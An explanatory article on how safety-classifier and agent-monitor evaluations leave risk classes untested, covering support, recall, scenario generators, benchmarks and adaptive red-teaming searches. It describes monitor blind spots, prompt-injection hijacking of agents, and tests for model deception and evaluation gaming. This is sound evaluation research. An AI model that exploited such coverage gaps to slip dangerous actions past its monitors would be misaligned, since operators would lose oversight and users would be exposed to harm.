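# Untested risk classes in classifier evaluation: how scenario sets leave them out, and what can then be claimed

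## Scenarios, risk classes and support

A safety classifier is a program that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as acceptable or dangerous. Developers place one between a chatbot and its users, or between an AI agent and the computer it works on, to stop dangerous messages or commands before they do harm. To test the classifier, an evaluator runs it on a collection of cases and counts how many of the dangerous ones it catches. Readers often get the result as a single percentage, which reflects only the kinds of danger in the collection. A collection may have hundreds of cases of one kind and none of another.

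### What a safety classifier does

Llama Guard, a content filter built at Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023), reads a user's prompt or a chatbot's response and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", it also lists which of six categories the text violates: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Newer filters have longer lists. The filter in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) starts with 28 categories, which operators can add to or narrow while the filter is in use.

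A monitor of agent actions judges what an AI agent is about to do. An agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls outside services on a user's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then blocks the next command or lets it run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, which approves or denies actions that a coding agent proposes to take outside its sandbox, the walled-off part of the machine where it may work freely. Both monitors can give a reason for a refusal, but each verdict is either to allow the action or to block it.

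A risk class is a category of harm, threat or dangerous action that someone uses to make a claim about a classifier. It doesn't have to be one of the classifier's output labels. Self-harm is both a risk class for Llama Guard and one of its labels. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the monitor should block: sending private data or secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and destroying things beyond repair. All four are risk classes, though the monitor outputs none of them as a label.

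### Scenarios and where they come from

A scenario is one test case. Engineers who test the vision systems of cars and drones use the word strictly. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a set of initial conditions that fully determines the state of the system and its surroundings. Tests of language models need a looser definition, in which a scenario can be a single prompt, a document, or a task together with the files, tools and websites an agent encounters while doing it.

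The scenario generator is whatever produces the scenarios, whether human authors, an existing dataset, a language model, a search procedure or logs of real use. Inan and colleagues took prompts from a dataset released by Anthropic, generated responses with one of Meta's models, and had an in-house team sort the prompt-response pairs into categories. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automated much more of the work. For each case, its program samples a source of risk (such as a webpage with hidden instructions), a way for the agent to fail and a resulting harm. A planner turns the sample into a blueprint, and other components write the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the data the tools return and the agent's replies. A scenario's intended class is the class it was written or generated to produce, which can differ from its realised class, the one that occurs when the scenario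 runs.

Support is the number of test cases that truly belong to a class, so it counts cases by their realised class. The term comes from ordinary machine learning. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the function *precision_recall_fscore_support* returns it as the number of occurrences of each label. The scenario distribution is the share of test cases in each class, and it can be very uneven. For example, the annotated prompts used for Llama Guard include 3,915 on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm.

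Support also depends on how finely the classes are divided. ATBench has 8 sources of risk, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, which makes 1,120 possible combinations, but it contains only 497 unsafe cases. Each case has one main label from each list, so at least 623 combinations have no case, even if the set covers every item on each list. Many of those combinations may be unrealistic, but anyone who claims that a test "covers the risk classes" still needs to say which list of classes they mean.

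### From counts to percentages

Evaluators record results in a confusion matrix, a table that sets the true answer against the classifier's answer. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, give a small one with 50 cases. Relabelled for a monitor of agent actions, it looks like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 5 | 25 |
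| Benign | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier blocks, here 20 of 25, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through, 5 of 25, or 20%, and always equals one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it blocks, 10 of 25, or 40%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are dangerous, 20 of 30, or 67%.

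Precision depends on the ratio of dangerous to benign cases, even when the classifier stays the same. If the 25 dangerous actions are placed among 2,500 benign ones and both error rates stay fixed, the monitor blocks 20 dangerous actions and 1,000 benign ones. Precision falls to about 2%, while recall is still 80%. Recall is unaffected by the benign cases, but it does depend on which dangerous cases are in the test, because some are easier to catch than others.

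One can compute recall for a single class $k$ in the same way:

$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{\text{cases of class } k \text{ that the classifier caught}}{\text{cases of class } k \text{ that it caught} + \text{cases of class } k \text{ that it missed}}$$

The denominator of recall for a class is the class's support. When support is zero, recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Classes as labels, and classes behind a yes or no

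If a classifier outputs risk classes as labels, its confusion matrix has a row for every class on the evaluator's list, and a careful reader can spot an untested class as a row of zeros. Evaluators can build such a matrix for Llama Guard and for the monitor in *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026). That monitor names a risk source, a failure mode and a harm for each agent run it judges unsafe.

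With a monitor that only blocks or allows, the matrix has two rows, dangerous and benign. The dangerous row combines all the risk classes, so a class with no cases doesn't leave an empty row. Even a complete and correct matrix therefore doesn't show whether the test included a given class.

A classifier's recall can depend heavily on which risk classes evaluators count. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review's recall on synthetic prompt injections (text planted to hijack the agent) is 99.3%. That figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and external uploads. Their footnote gives recall over all the categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, as 90.2%. The drop comes entirely from counting more classes. It may overstate the danger, because they say most of the extra misses were actions not serious enough to block, often in line with researchers'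 own judgement.

A yes-or-no output doesn't show which class a case belongs to, so someone has to tag the test cases by class. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures in pelvic X-rays. After a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, recall turned out to be 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones. Tagging alone can't reveal an empty class, because it only sorts the cases already in the test set. To learn that a type of fracture is absent, the radiologist needs a list of types drawn up without looking at the test set.

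Evaluators can also lose category information from a classifier that does output labels, if they merge those labels into one score. For moderation tools that rate each category separately, Inan and colleagues use the highest category score as a single binary score and don't check whether that category is the right one. A model can detect harm much more often than it identifies the type of harm. On ATBench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 flagged 87.1% of the unsafe runs and named the correct harm for 30.2% of them.

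### Telling an empty class from its neighbours

Several other conditions resemble an empty class. An evaluator might use 500 unsafe prompts to test a content filter with labels, then ask how well the filter does on self-harm.

If none of the 500 prompts concerns self-harm, that class is unexercised. Its support is zero, and the test contains no observation of the filter's behaviour on it. Software can give an unexercised class the same score as one the classifier got wrong. The documentation of scikit-learn's *classification_report*, which prints results for each class, includes an example with two unexercised classes, both with a recall of 0.00. In another example on the same page, a class with one true case, which the classifier got wrong, also has a recall of 0.00. Only the support column in the printed table distinguishes this measured failure from the placeholder zeros of the unexercised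 classes. Those two classes have rows only because the user supplied a list of classes that includes them.

Now suppose that 4 of the 500 prompts concern self-harm and the filter catches all 4. Recall is 100%, but a single miss would have made it 75%, so this class is thinly exercised. Self-harm is close to thinly exercised in Llama Guard's own data too. Inan and colleagues randomly set aside a quarter of their data for evaluation, which would leave about 22 of the 89 self-harm prompts, so one error would shift recall by more than four points. No fixed number separates thin from adequate support. The threshold depends on how precise an estimate the claim requires, which is a matter of statistical bounds.

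A filter may also never predict a class. Suppose the test has 40 self-harm prompts and the filter never outputs that label. Recall for the label is 0 out of 40, which is a measured failure. This time precision is undefined, because there are no predictions to divide by. The filter might still have marked all 40 prompts unsafe under "violence", in which case it blocks the prompts it should but gives them the wrong label.

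It is harder to tell whether self-harm was tested when the taxonomy, the list of classes, omits it. Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, has no self-harm category, but Inan and colleagues tested it on self-harm prompts, so a class can be absent from a classifier's list and present in the test. If the evaluator's list also lacks the class, the prompts may be placed in another class and not counted separately. Llama Guard's criminal planning category, for example, covers arson, kidnapping and theft, and includes only items that fit none of the other five categories. Its 3,915 prompts are ample support for criminal planning, but the total doesn't show how many, if any, concern kidnapping. Longer lists help only for a while, because detailed risks change much faster than any fixed list of labels (*AgentDoG 1.5*, 2026).

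Finally, self-harm might be rare in real use. The deployment mix is the share of each risk class among the dangerous cases that a classifier receives in use, and it may differ from the scenario distribution. If one unsafe prompt in 10,000 concerned self-harm, an evaluator could still write 200 self-harm prompts for the test. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the unusual dangerous situations. A class can also be common in use but absent from the test. Guerin and colleagues note that scoring a monitor on a fixed dataset assumes that the dataset represents the conditions of use, and that this assumption needs strong justification in practice.

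Rarity is a poor guide to importance. In a set of chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, doctors were already treating 80% of the collapsed lungs with a drain. The classifier's precision was 90% on these cases and 60% on the untreated minority, which can be fatal.

### A running example

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A company sells a coding agent with a monitor that blocks or allows each action. Its safety policy names five kinds of dangerous action. Four resemble the kinds on OpenAI's list for Auto-review. The fifth is unauthorised purchases, which correspond to the unauthorised transactions that *AgentDoG* lists under financial harm. The company tests the monitor on 1,000 dangerous actions.

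| Risk class | Support | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| Destructive actions | 250 | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Credential misuse | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Weakening of security settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | no value |
| Unauthorised purchases | 0 | 0 | 0 | no value |
| All dangerous actions | 1,000 | 925 | 75 | 92.5% |

The test contains no benign actions, so it gives no false-positive rate or meaningful precision. A monitor that blocked everything would score 100% recall on it. For auto mode, Anthropic measured false positives separately, on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The invented company would need a similar measurement.

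The class names in the table come from the company's scenario tags. The monitor's output gives only the dangerous row of a two-by-two matrix, with 925 actions blocked and 75 allowed. A test of only exfiltration attempts, with 925 of 1,000 blocked, would give the same row.

The company then publishes one sentence: "Our monitor catches 92.5% of dangerous actions." Real announcements take this form. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study. An engineer at the invented company might mean only that the monitor stopped 925 of these 1,000 actions. A security officer might read the figure as a forecast for exfiltration, destruction and credential misuse, if they occur in roughly the same proportions as in the test. A customer who has given the agent a company credit card will probably assume that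 the figure also covers purchases. Which of these readings is the company entitled to claim?

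## How the design of a scenario set leaves classes out

Whether the invented company can claim anything about unauthorised purchases depends partly on why that class had no cases. The class could have been left out before any scenario ran. The people who planned the test may have worked from a list that omitted it, random sampling may have missed it, or the company may have reused a dataset that never included it. If a language model wrote the scenarios, it may have covered only other risks or refused to write about this one. For a few classes, the law prohibits testers from creating cases. Running more scenarios from the same source reliably fills the gap only when random sampling missed the class by chance.

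### Classes that the list omits

Scenario generators usually start from a list of risks, and a class that isn't on the list gets cases only by accident. The company's safety policy includes purchases as a risk class, but its test authors may have used a list written before the agent could pay for things, in which case the test would cover at most four of the policy's five classes.

A list of safety categories can also remove existing cases. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) describes a test built around seven such categories. The paper takes prompts from MultiJail, an existing set of 315 harmful prompts, and keeps only those that fall into the seven.

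Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, describe ESRRSim, a program that tests language models for seven categories of strategic misbehaviour, including deception and gaming of evaluations. They divide these into 20 subcategories and don't claim that the list is exhaustive. Anyone can add a category without changing the rest of the program, but noticing that one is missing is harder, and until someone does, the program won't write scenarios for it.

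One way to check for missing risk classes is to compare the list with a document written by other people, such as a law, a usage policy or a collection of incident reports. For a coding agent, the tools it can use are a good place to start. An agent with a company credit card can make an unauthorised purchase even if the list leaves purchases out.

### Absence by chance and absence by construction

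Suppose now that the list is complete and a program picks the class of each scenario at random. Evaluators do something similar when they sample dangerous cases from logs of real use. If a class makes up a share $p$ of what the source produces, each draw misses it with probability $1-p$. The probability that $N$ independent draws all miss it is

$$P(\text{support} = 0) = (1-p)^N$$

If a class has a share of 0.1%, the probability that it is absent from 1,000 draws, the size of the company's test, is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If a list has ten such classes, a test of that size will miss about four on average, and the chance that all ten appear is about 1%. The table gives the probability of absence for other shares and sizes.

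| Share of the class | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chance can plausibly explain a missing class only if the class is rare. If purchases made up 1% of the source's output, a sample of 1,000 would contain none only about once in 23,000 tries, so if the company found none, it should suspect that its source can't produce them.

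Drawing more scenarios does fix gaps that are due to chance. A class that makes up 0.1% of the population sampled has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 random draws. If there are ten such classes, it takes about 5,300 draws to have a 95% chance that all of them appear, and a class that appears only once is still barely tested.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, and often they aren't. Test authors may write a few templates and vary each one many times. If 1,000 scenarios come from 50 templates with 20 variations each, only 50 draws decide which classes appear. A class with a 0.1% share then has about a 95% chance of being absent, even though the test has 1,000 cases.

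In the bottom row of the table, the source can't produce the class at all, so $p$ is zero and the probability of absence is 100% for any $N$. For example, a test environment without a payment tool can't contain an unauthorised purchase, however many scenarios the company runs in it. The results show a count of zero both in this case and when a class is missing by chance. To tell the two apart, the company has to look at how its source works, or draw many more cases and see whether the class turns up.

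Both kinds can occur in the same tool. Giskard's *Generators* page documents a set of scenario generators for testing AI agents. The broadest covers eight categories of harm, including discrimination, illegal activities and chemical weapons. If the user sets a maximum number of scenarios, the generator divides that number among the categories at random and skips any category that gets none. With a maximum of 15 and equal chances for all eight, it would skip a given category with probability $(7/8)^{15}$, about 13%, so on average about one of the eight would be skipped. If the user sets no maximum, each category gets five scenarios by default, so none of the eight is skipped.

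Other settings of the tool necessarily remove cases. The Crescendo generator steers a conversation step by step towards a harmful objective, so it produces nothing if the user limits the test to single messages. Self-harm is one of Crescendo's objectives but isn't among the eight categories of the broader generator, so a user who chooses single messages loses the self-harm cases. Generators that check answers against the user's own documents produce nothing if the user supplies none. Giskard warns users that if they drop a generator, the report won't include the failures it would have found.

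The usual remedy for chance gaps is a quota, a fixed number of scenarios for each class. The company could keep its total of 1,000 and write 200 for each of its five classes. Exfiltration would drop from 700 cases to 200, which would make its results less precise. The overall score would also change meaning, because every class would count equally. The company still couldn't fill the quota for purchases until the test environment had a payment tool.

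### Gaps inherited from older datasets

Evaluators rarely write every case from scratch. When a new test reuses old data, as Llama Guard's did, it also inherits the gaps in that data. Two papers from 2024 measured such gaps in several datasets by sorting their cases into one common list of categories.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drew 314 specific risks from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and grouped them into 45 broader categories. It then checked three well-regarded sets of harmful prompts against those categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. For 21 of the 45, at most one set had any coverage. None of the sets covered automated decision-making (such as deciding who gets a loan), non-consensual nudity, or discrimination against protected groups.

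SALAD-Bench merges eight earlier datasets and still lacks 13 of the 45 categories. Merging helps only if the datasets have different gaps. Some of the omissions may be deliberate, though. The list combines European, American and Chinese rules, and many developers wouldn't want a classifier to block everything that could count as "disrupting social order", another category that all three sets lack.

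For their own benchmark, Zeng and colleagues wrote 5 to 10 basic prompts for each of the 314 risks, then rephrased them in unusual dialects and with appeals to authority, for a total of 5,694 prompts. Testing each risk separately showed that models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many were much more willing when the target was gender or occupation. If the benchmark had only set a quota for hate speech as a whole, it could have met that quota without any prompts about occupation.

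*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) started from the category lists of ten earlier datasets. The team merged the lists and had GPT-4 sort the datasets' prompts into the merged list. When a prompt fitted no category, four team members read it and decided whether to add or split a category. They repeated this until they agreed on 44 categories. Together, the ten datasets leaned towards fraud, sexual content, breaking into computer systems and social stereotypes. Self-harm had roughly a third as many prompts as fraud, and crimes against animals and violations of personal data were also scarce.

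Xie and colleagues corrected the imbalance with a quota of ten prompts per category, 440 in all. After they removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had fewer than ten left, so they wrote new prompts. Only 26 of the final 440 are identical to a prompt in the older datasets. They then rephrased each prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, other languages and ciphers, which added 8,800 cases. These cases test whether wording matters, but they add no new requests or categories. The quota ensures that each of the 44 categories is tested, but with only ten requests in each, one changed answer moves a category's score by ten points.

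The two ways of making a list can miss different classes. Xie and colleagues could discover a category only if at least one of the ten datasets had prompts for it. The list from regulations and policies can include a class for which nobody has data, as long as a government or company has written it down.

Safety benchmarks still seem to depend on lists of known risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 of them, or 81%, test only predefined, known risks. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that people already anticipate, for example by automatically altering known attacks. Five test for problems long familiar from other branches of machine learning, and two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 are explicit about their blind spots.

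The 81% figure means that a list written in advance limits what most published tests cover. It doesn't measure how many classes are empty, because a benchmark can include scenarios for every entry on its list. Even the 33 benchmarks that search more widely mostly search within categories that already have names.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks by ten categories of risk. They counted a benchmark towards a category only if the category was one of its stated targets.

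| Risk category | Benchmarks that target it |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Effects on the physical world and other systems | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

The robustness category here includes agents that act on hallucinated facts or behave safely in one situation and unsafely in an equivalent one. Seven benchmarks cover it as a secondary topic. One author assigned the categories and language models flagged doubtful entries, so another reader might categorize one or two benchmarks differently.

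Even when a broad risk category has many benchmarks, a specific class within it may be untested. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so the software around it periodically replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may go on to delete files without asking. Li, Fung and colleagues cite real incidents of this kind, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it. The six memory benchmarks concentrate on attackers who plant false or malicious content, whereas this failure can happen without an attacker.

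### When a language model writes the scenarios

A language model can quickly write thousands of scenarios, but they are often versions of the same few, so quotas can still be hard to fill.

Scenario sets leave classes out partly because of the instructions given to the generator. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives its generator existing attack prompts and reports of real AI incidents, and asks for new prompts that cover "the same or related harms", so the output will mostly have the same classes as the input. The incident reports can add classes that older datasets lack, but only those in which somebody noticed and reported an incident. *AutoRed* (2025) compares several automated methods and concludes that those starting from a fixed set of prompts don't uncover a broad enough range of weaknesses.

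Wording is also easier to vary than the type of harm. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), people who assemble such data often enrich the vocabulary but neglect the balance between kinds of harmful intent. In *Active Attacks* (2025), prompts from earlier automated methods fell into a single hazard category, and the paper's improved method reached only 6 of 11.

Refusals are another possible cause. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write a test case can look like one. If the program discards refusals and keeps generating scenarios, the set can reach its planned size with few or no scenarios from the refused class. The losses would probably be worst for the most dangerous classes, because models refuse requests about those most firmly.

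The evidence that a generator's refusals can leave a class without prompts is mostly indirect. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* used models with limited safety training to write its hostile prompts, and set a quota of 100 per category for one of them. This choice suggests that the researchers expected trouble from more cautious models, but it doesn't show that refusals would have left any class empty. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all trained to refuse harmful requests, and still obtained prompts for all 314 risks. However, human experts revised those prompts over several rounds, so a fully automatic program might do worse. An evaluator can settle the question for a particular test by counting the generator's refusals in each class.

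ESRRSim combines quotas with a guard against repetition. Kumarage and colleagues match each of their seven risk categories with three or four suitable types of scenario, such as games with hidden information or long-term planning, for a total of 25 pairs. They aimed for 50 approved scenarios per pair, or 1,250 in total, and the finished set has 1,052.

Kumarage and colleagues withhold earlier scenarios from the model that writes new ones, because a model that is shown existing examples tends to produce minor variations on them. A different model compares each draft with the approved scenarios for the same pair and sends it back if it is too similar to any of them. This second model also tracks overused plots. For instance, once four approved scenarios rely on a monitoring system that happens to be offline, it rejects a fifth. After ten rounds of revision, the program accepts the best attempt,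 so some repetition can still get through.

The quota applies to each pair of category and scenario type and doesn't require a scenario for each of the 20 subcategories, so a category could meet its target while one of its subcategories had no scenarios. Scenarios also count toward the quota by the class they are intended to produce, and some don't produce that class when they run.

### Sameness inside a class

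A class can have many cases that all test nearly the same thing. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much existing agent benchmarks miss in settings they already cover, such as email or travel booking. Their program, SafeAudit, gives a language model the agent's tools and prompts it for sequences of tool calls that an ordinary user might trigger. The model then identifies how each sequence could go wrong, for instance if the agent picks the wrong item in a search, acts on outdated information, or fails to check that an action worked. SafeAudit turns these patterns into concrete cases with different users and styles of instruction. In the main experiment it produced 25 patterns per setting and 20 cases per pattern, or 500 cases per setting.

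To decide whether the old benchmark already covers a new case, Chen and colleagues turn the benchmark into safety rules. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a short rule that would have prevented the failure. They reduce these to a small set that still makes every benchmark case safe, and add the rules one by one to the agent's instructions. If the agent still fails a new case under all the rules, the case counts as uncovered:

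$$\text{uncovered rate} = \frac{\text{new cases still unsafe under all the rules}}{\text{all new cases}}$$

The uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across 12 settings from three benchmarks, with three small models as the agent. With newer models, on five settings from one of the benchmarks, the rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B.

The experiment also shows how narrow plain prompting can be. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked a language model directly for unsafe patterns, without listing tool sequences. In the health setting, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate was 20.2% for the direct request and 69.6% for SafeAudit. SafeAudit beat both this method and an existing one based on risk categories in 31 of 36 comparisons.

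The uncovered rate is a share of the cases that SafeAudit wrote, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean that a benchmark misses 40% of all dangers. The rate also depends on the agent. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate partly to its skill at applying the rules to new situations, so the same benchmark looks more complete when the agent is stronger. A weak agent may fail a case that an existing rule covers. The language model that judged safety has a reported accuracy of 91.5%, so its mistakes could account for much of a rate near 6%. With a different judge, the rate for email fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

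In a separate experiment, the rate rose with the number of cases and then levelled off. It may have levelled off only because the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases, so a low or stable rate is weak evidence that a benchmark is complete.

The individual failures are more convincing than the rates. In one, the user asks the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in it. The agent answers the right email but uses the link from a different, forwarded email that may be malicious. The company could fill a quota of 200 purchase scenarios with unrequested purchases and never test a payment that the user wanted but the agent sent to the wrong place.

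### Classes that testers can't freely produce

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of a class for which testers can't freely create or collect test cases. Making or possessing it is a crime in many countries, and testing a safety system isn't always a defence. A developer could set a quota for the class and have no lawful way to meet it. In November 2025 the UK government announced a change in the law to let authorised testers check whether AI models can generate such material. Such permission is enough for evaluating a classifier only if it covers the test cases the classifier has to judge.

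For other classes, testers may lawfully write the cases but have ethical reasons not to publish them. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* omits its prompts because they are sensitive, and readers are asked to get in touch for details. Kumarage and colleagues restrict access to their detailed scenarios and scoring guides, since a developer could use them to train a model to evade detection. These precautions are reasonable, but they make cases for sensitive classes harder to share than cases for harmless ones. The next evaluator has to request access, write the cases again, or leave the class untested.

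A tester can use fake data and fake accounts to stage most of the dangerous actions a coding agent might take, so those actions don't raise this difficulty. For example, the invented company could test unauthorised purchases with a dummy credit card and a shop that exists only inside the test environment.

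## How classes go missing while scenarios run

Suppose the invented company adds a dummy credit card and a test shop to its environment, then writes 100 new scenarios for each of its five classes. Even with this balanced plan, the monitor may still never be tested on an unauthorised purchase. A scenario gives the coding agent an opportunity to make one, but the monitor has a purchase to judge only if the agent proposes it. The agent may instead refuse, finish the task safely, or do something dangerous of another kind. In a content filter test, by contrast, a self-harm prompt is itself the test case, so the tester knows its class before the test starts.

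### Intended and realised classes

The elicitation rate of a class is the share of its scenarios in which the agent proposes the intended action. Suppose the company's agent is easily induced to send data away but hardly ever to spend money. Its rates are 60% for data exfiltration, 30% for destructive actions, 5% for credential misuse, 1% for weakening of security settings and 0% for unauthorised purchases. The rows of this table are the intended classes and the columns are the realised ones.

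| Intended class | Exfiltration | Destruction | Credentials | Settings | Purchases | No dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Destruction | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Credentials | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Purchases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Support | 60 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0 | |

Only 96 of the 500 scenarios contain anything for the monitor to catch, and 62.5% of those are exfiltration. Purchases are no better tested than they were in the company's first test, even though 100 scenarios now carry that label. If the company counted scenarios by intended class, it would report a support of 100 for every class.

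It might also credit the monitor with the agent's caution. All 100 purchase scenarios ended without an unauthorised purchase, which is a fair result for the agent and the monitor together. But the monitor did not contribute to that result, which may not hold once the company puts a different model in the agent.

The company would need about 1,200 scenarios to get 60 cases of credential misuse and about 6,000 to get 60 cases involving security settings. No number of scenarios would be enough to get 60 cases involving purchases.

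In this example, every dangerous action belongs to the class the company had in mind, but real agents don't always take the kind of action a scenario was designed to test. If eight of the purchase scenarios had ended with the agent using a stored password without permission, the purchases row would show eight cases under credentials. Support for credential misuse would rise from 5 to 13, and support for purchases would still be zero.

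To fill in such a table, someone has to work out what happened in each run. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that come across hidden malicious instructions while doing ordinary office tasks. Each scenario pairs one of nine entry points, such as a file or a message from another agent, with one of five effects, such as data tampering or disclosure of information. A risk counts as realised only if evidence from the run confirms both the entry point and the effect. It doesn't count as realised if the agent only agrees to the attack, or tries it and fails.

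The realised class also depends on the labelling rule. Kuang and colleagues label the direct effect, so if an agent overwrites a configuration file and a service then crashes, they record data tampering. Another evaluator might record the crash instead. When 20 people with relevant backgrounds sorted 11 scenarios without seeing the intended labels, the majority chose the intended label every time, though for one of the effects the majority was only 75%.

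EvoRiskBench also gives a real example of evenly distributed scenarios producing unevenly distributed attack successes. It has ten scenarios for each of the 45 pairs, and each model ran all 450 in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and memory), for 1,350 runs per model. Attacks succeeded in about 794 runs (58.81%) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and about 60 (4.44%) with Claude Opus 5. Of those 60, 17 came from one pair, in which instructions from the network led the agent to destroy something important. That leaves 43 successes for the other 44 pairs, so at least one pair had none.

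Those counts include only successful attacks. A monitor would also judge failed attempts, so its support could be higher. Even so, an evaluator who used Claude Opus 5 to produce dangerous actions would probably end up with many classes that had few or no cases, using the same scenarios that yielded hundreds of cases with DeepSeek. Kuang and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to the model's cyber-safety mechanisms, which often refused or interrupted risky operations. A safer agent therefore makes the monitor harder to test, because it produces fewer dangerous actions for the monitor to judge.

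An evaluator can get around this by using a less cautious agent, or by writing the dangerous actions by hand and running the monitor on them. Either method can fill the purchases column, but the cases may be less realistic because the deployed agent might make an unauthorised purchase differently.

### Searches that follow failures

Instead of following quotas, an adaptive search decides as it goes how many scenarios each class gets, using the results so far. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built such a search for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It has three roles: a Challenger writes the tests, a Target takes them, and a Judge decides whether the Target failed. Each round has seven steps:

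1. The program summarises the tests, failures and scores so far in each risk category.
2. It picks a risk category and an attack strategy.
3. If it can, it retrieves a related case from an existing dataset.
4. The Challenger writes a new test, which has to differ from recent ones.
5. The Target answers, or acts with mock tools if it is an agent.
6. The Judge decides whether the Target failed, rates the severity and suggests a follow-up.
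7. The program scores the result and saves it for the next round.

Classes can go missing at step 2. The program first scans each category once. After that it relies mainly on Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide trials among options whose payoffs are unknown. For a category $r$ with $n_r$ tests and $f_r$ failures, it draws a random number

$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

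and tests the category with the highest draw. The draws for a category cluster around its failure rate, more tightly as tests accumulate. A category with many failures therefore usually wins, and one with few tests sometimes wins by luck. Apart from the initial scan, this luck is what keeps the search exploring.

A category with no early failures soon has little chance of being selected again. Suppose one category has produced 20 failures in 30 tests and another has produced none. The category with no failures has the higher draw 12.5% of the time after one test, 2% after three, and about 0.008% after ten. The chance never reaches zero, but competition from other categories reduces it further.

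Zhang and colleagues describe a run that tested a chat model in 12 categories over 99 rounds. The first 12 rounds tested each category once and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, in a category for false claims that later reasoning builds on. Of the 87 rounds after the first 12, 58 went to the two weakest categories, which left 29 for the other ten, or about three each. In another run, with 282 tests in 17 categories, hallucination got 75 tests and two categories got four each.

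A single early test is weak evidence that a category is safe. If a fifth of the possible tests in a category would make the Target fail, one test misses the weakness 80% of the time. The rule that new tests must differ from old ones doesn't help, because it changes the wording, role or setting of a test after the program has chosen the category.

The method makes sense for finding failures. For every Target with a baseline, CART found more of them than replaying fixed prompts did. Zhang and colleagues warn that its failure rates don't estimate how common failures are in deployment, and that a score of zero doesn't prove safety. Testing a monitor on the collected failures and publishing its overall recall is a problem, because the scenario distribution then mostly reflects where the search succeeded early.

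The number of realised cases also depends on which model writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues tested one Target with all 49 pairings of seven models as Challenger and Judge. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, and the choice of Challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation. They ran each pairing only once, so some of the variation could be chance. Still, a class may have a low elicitation rate only because the Challenger wrote poor tests.

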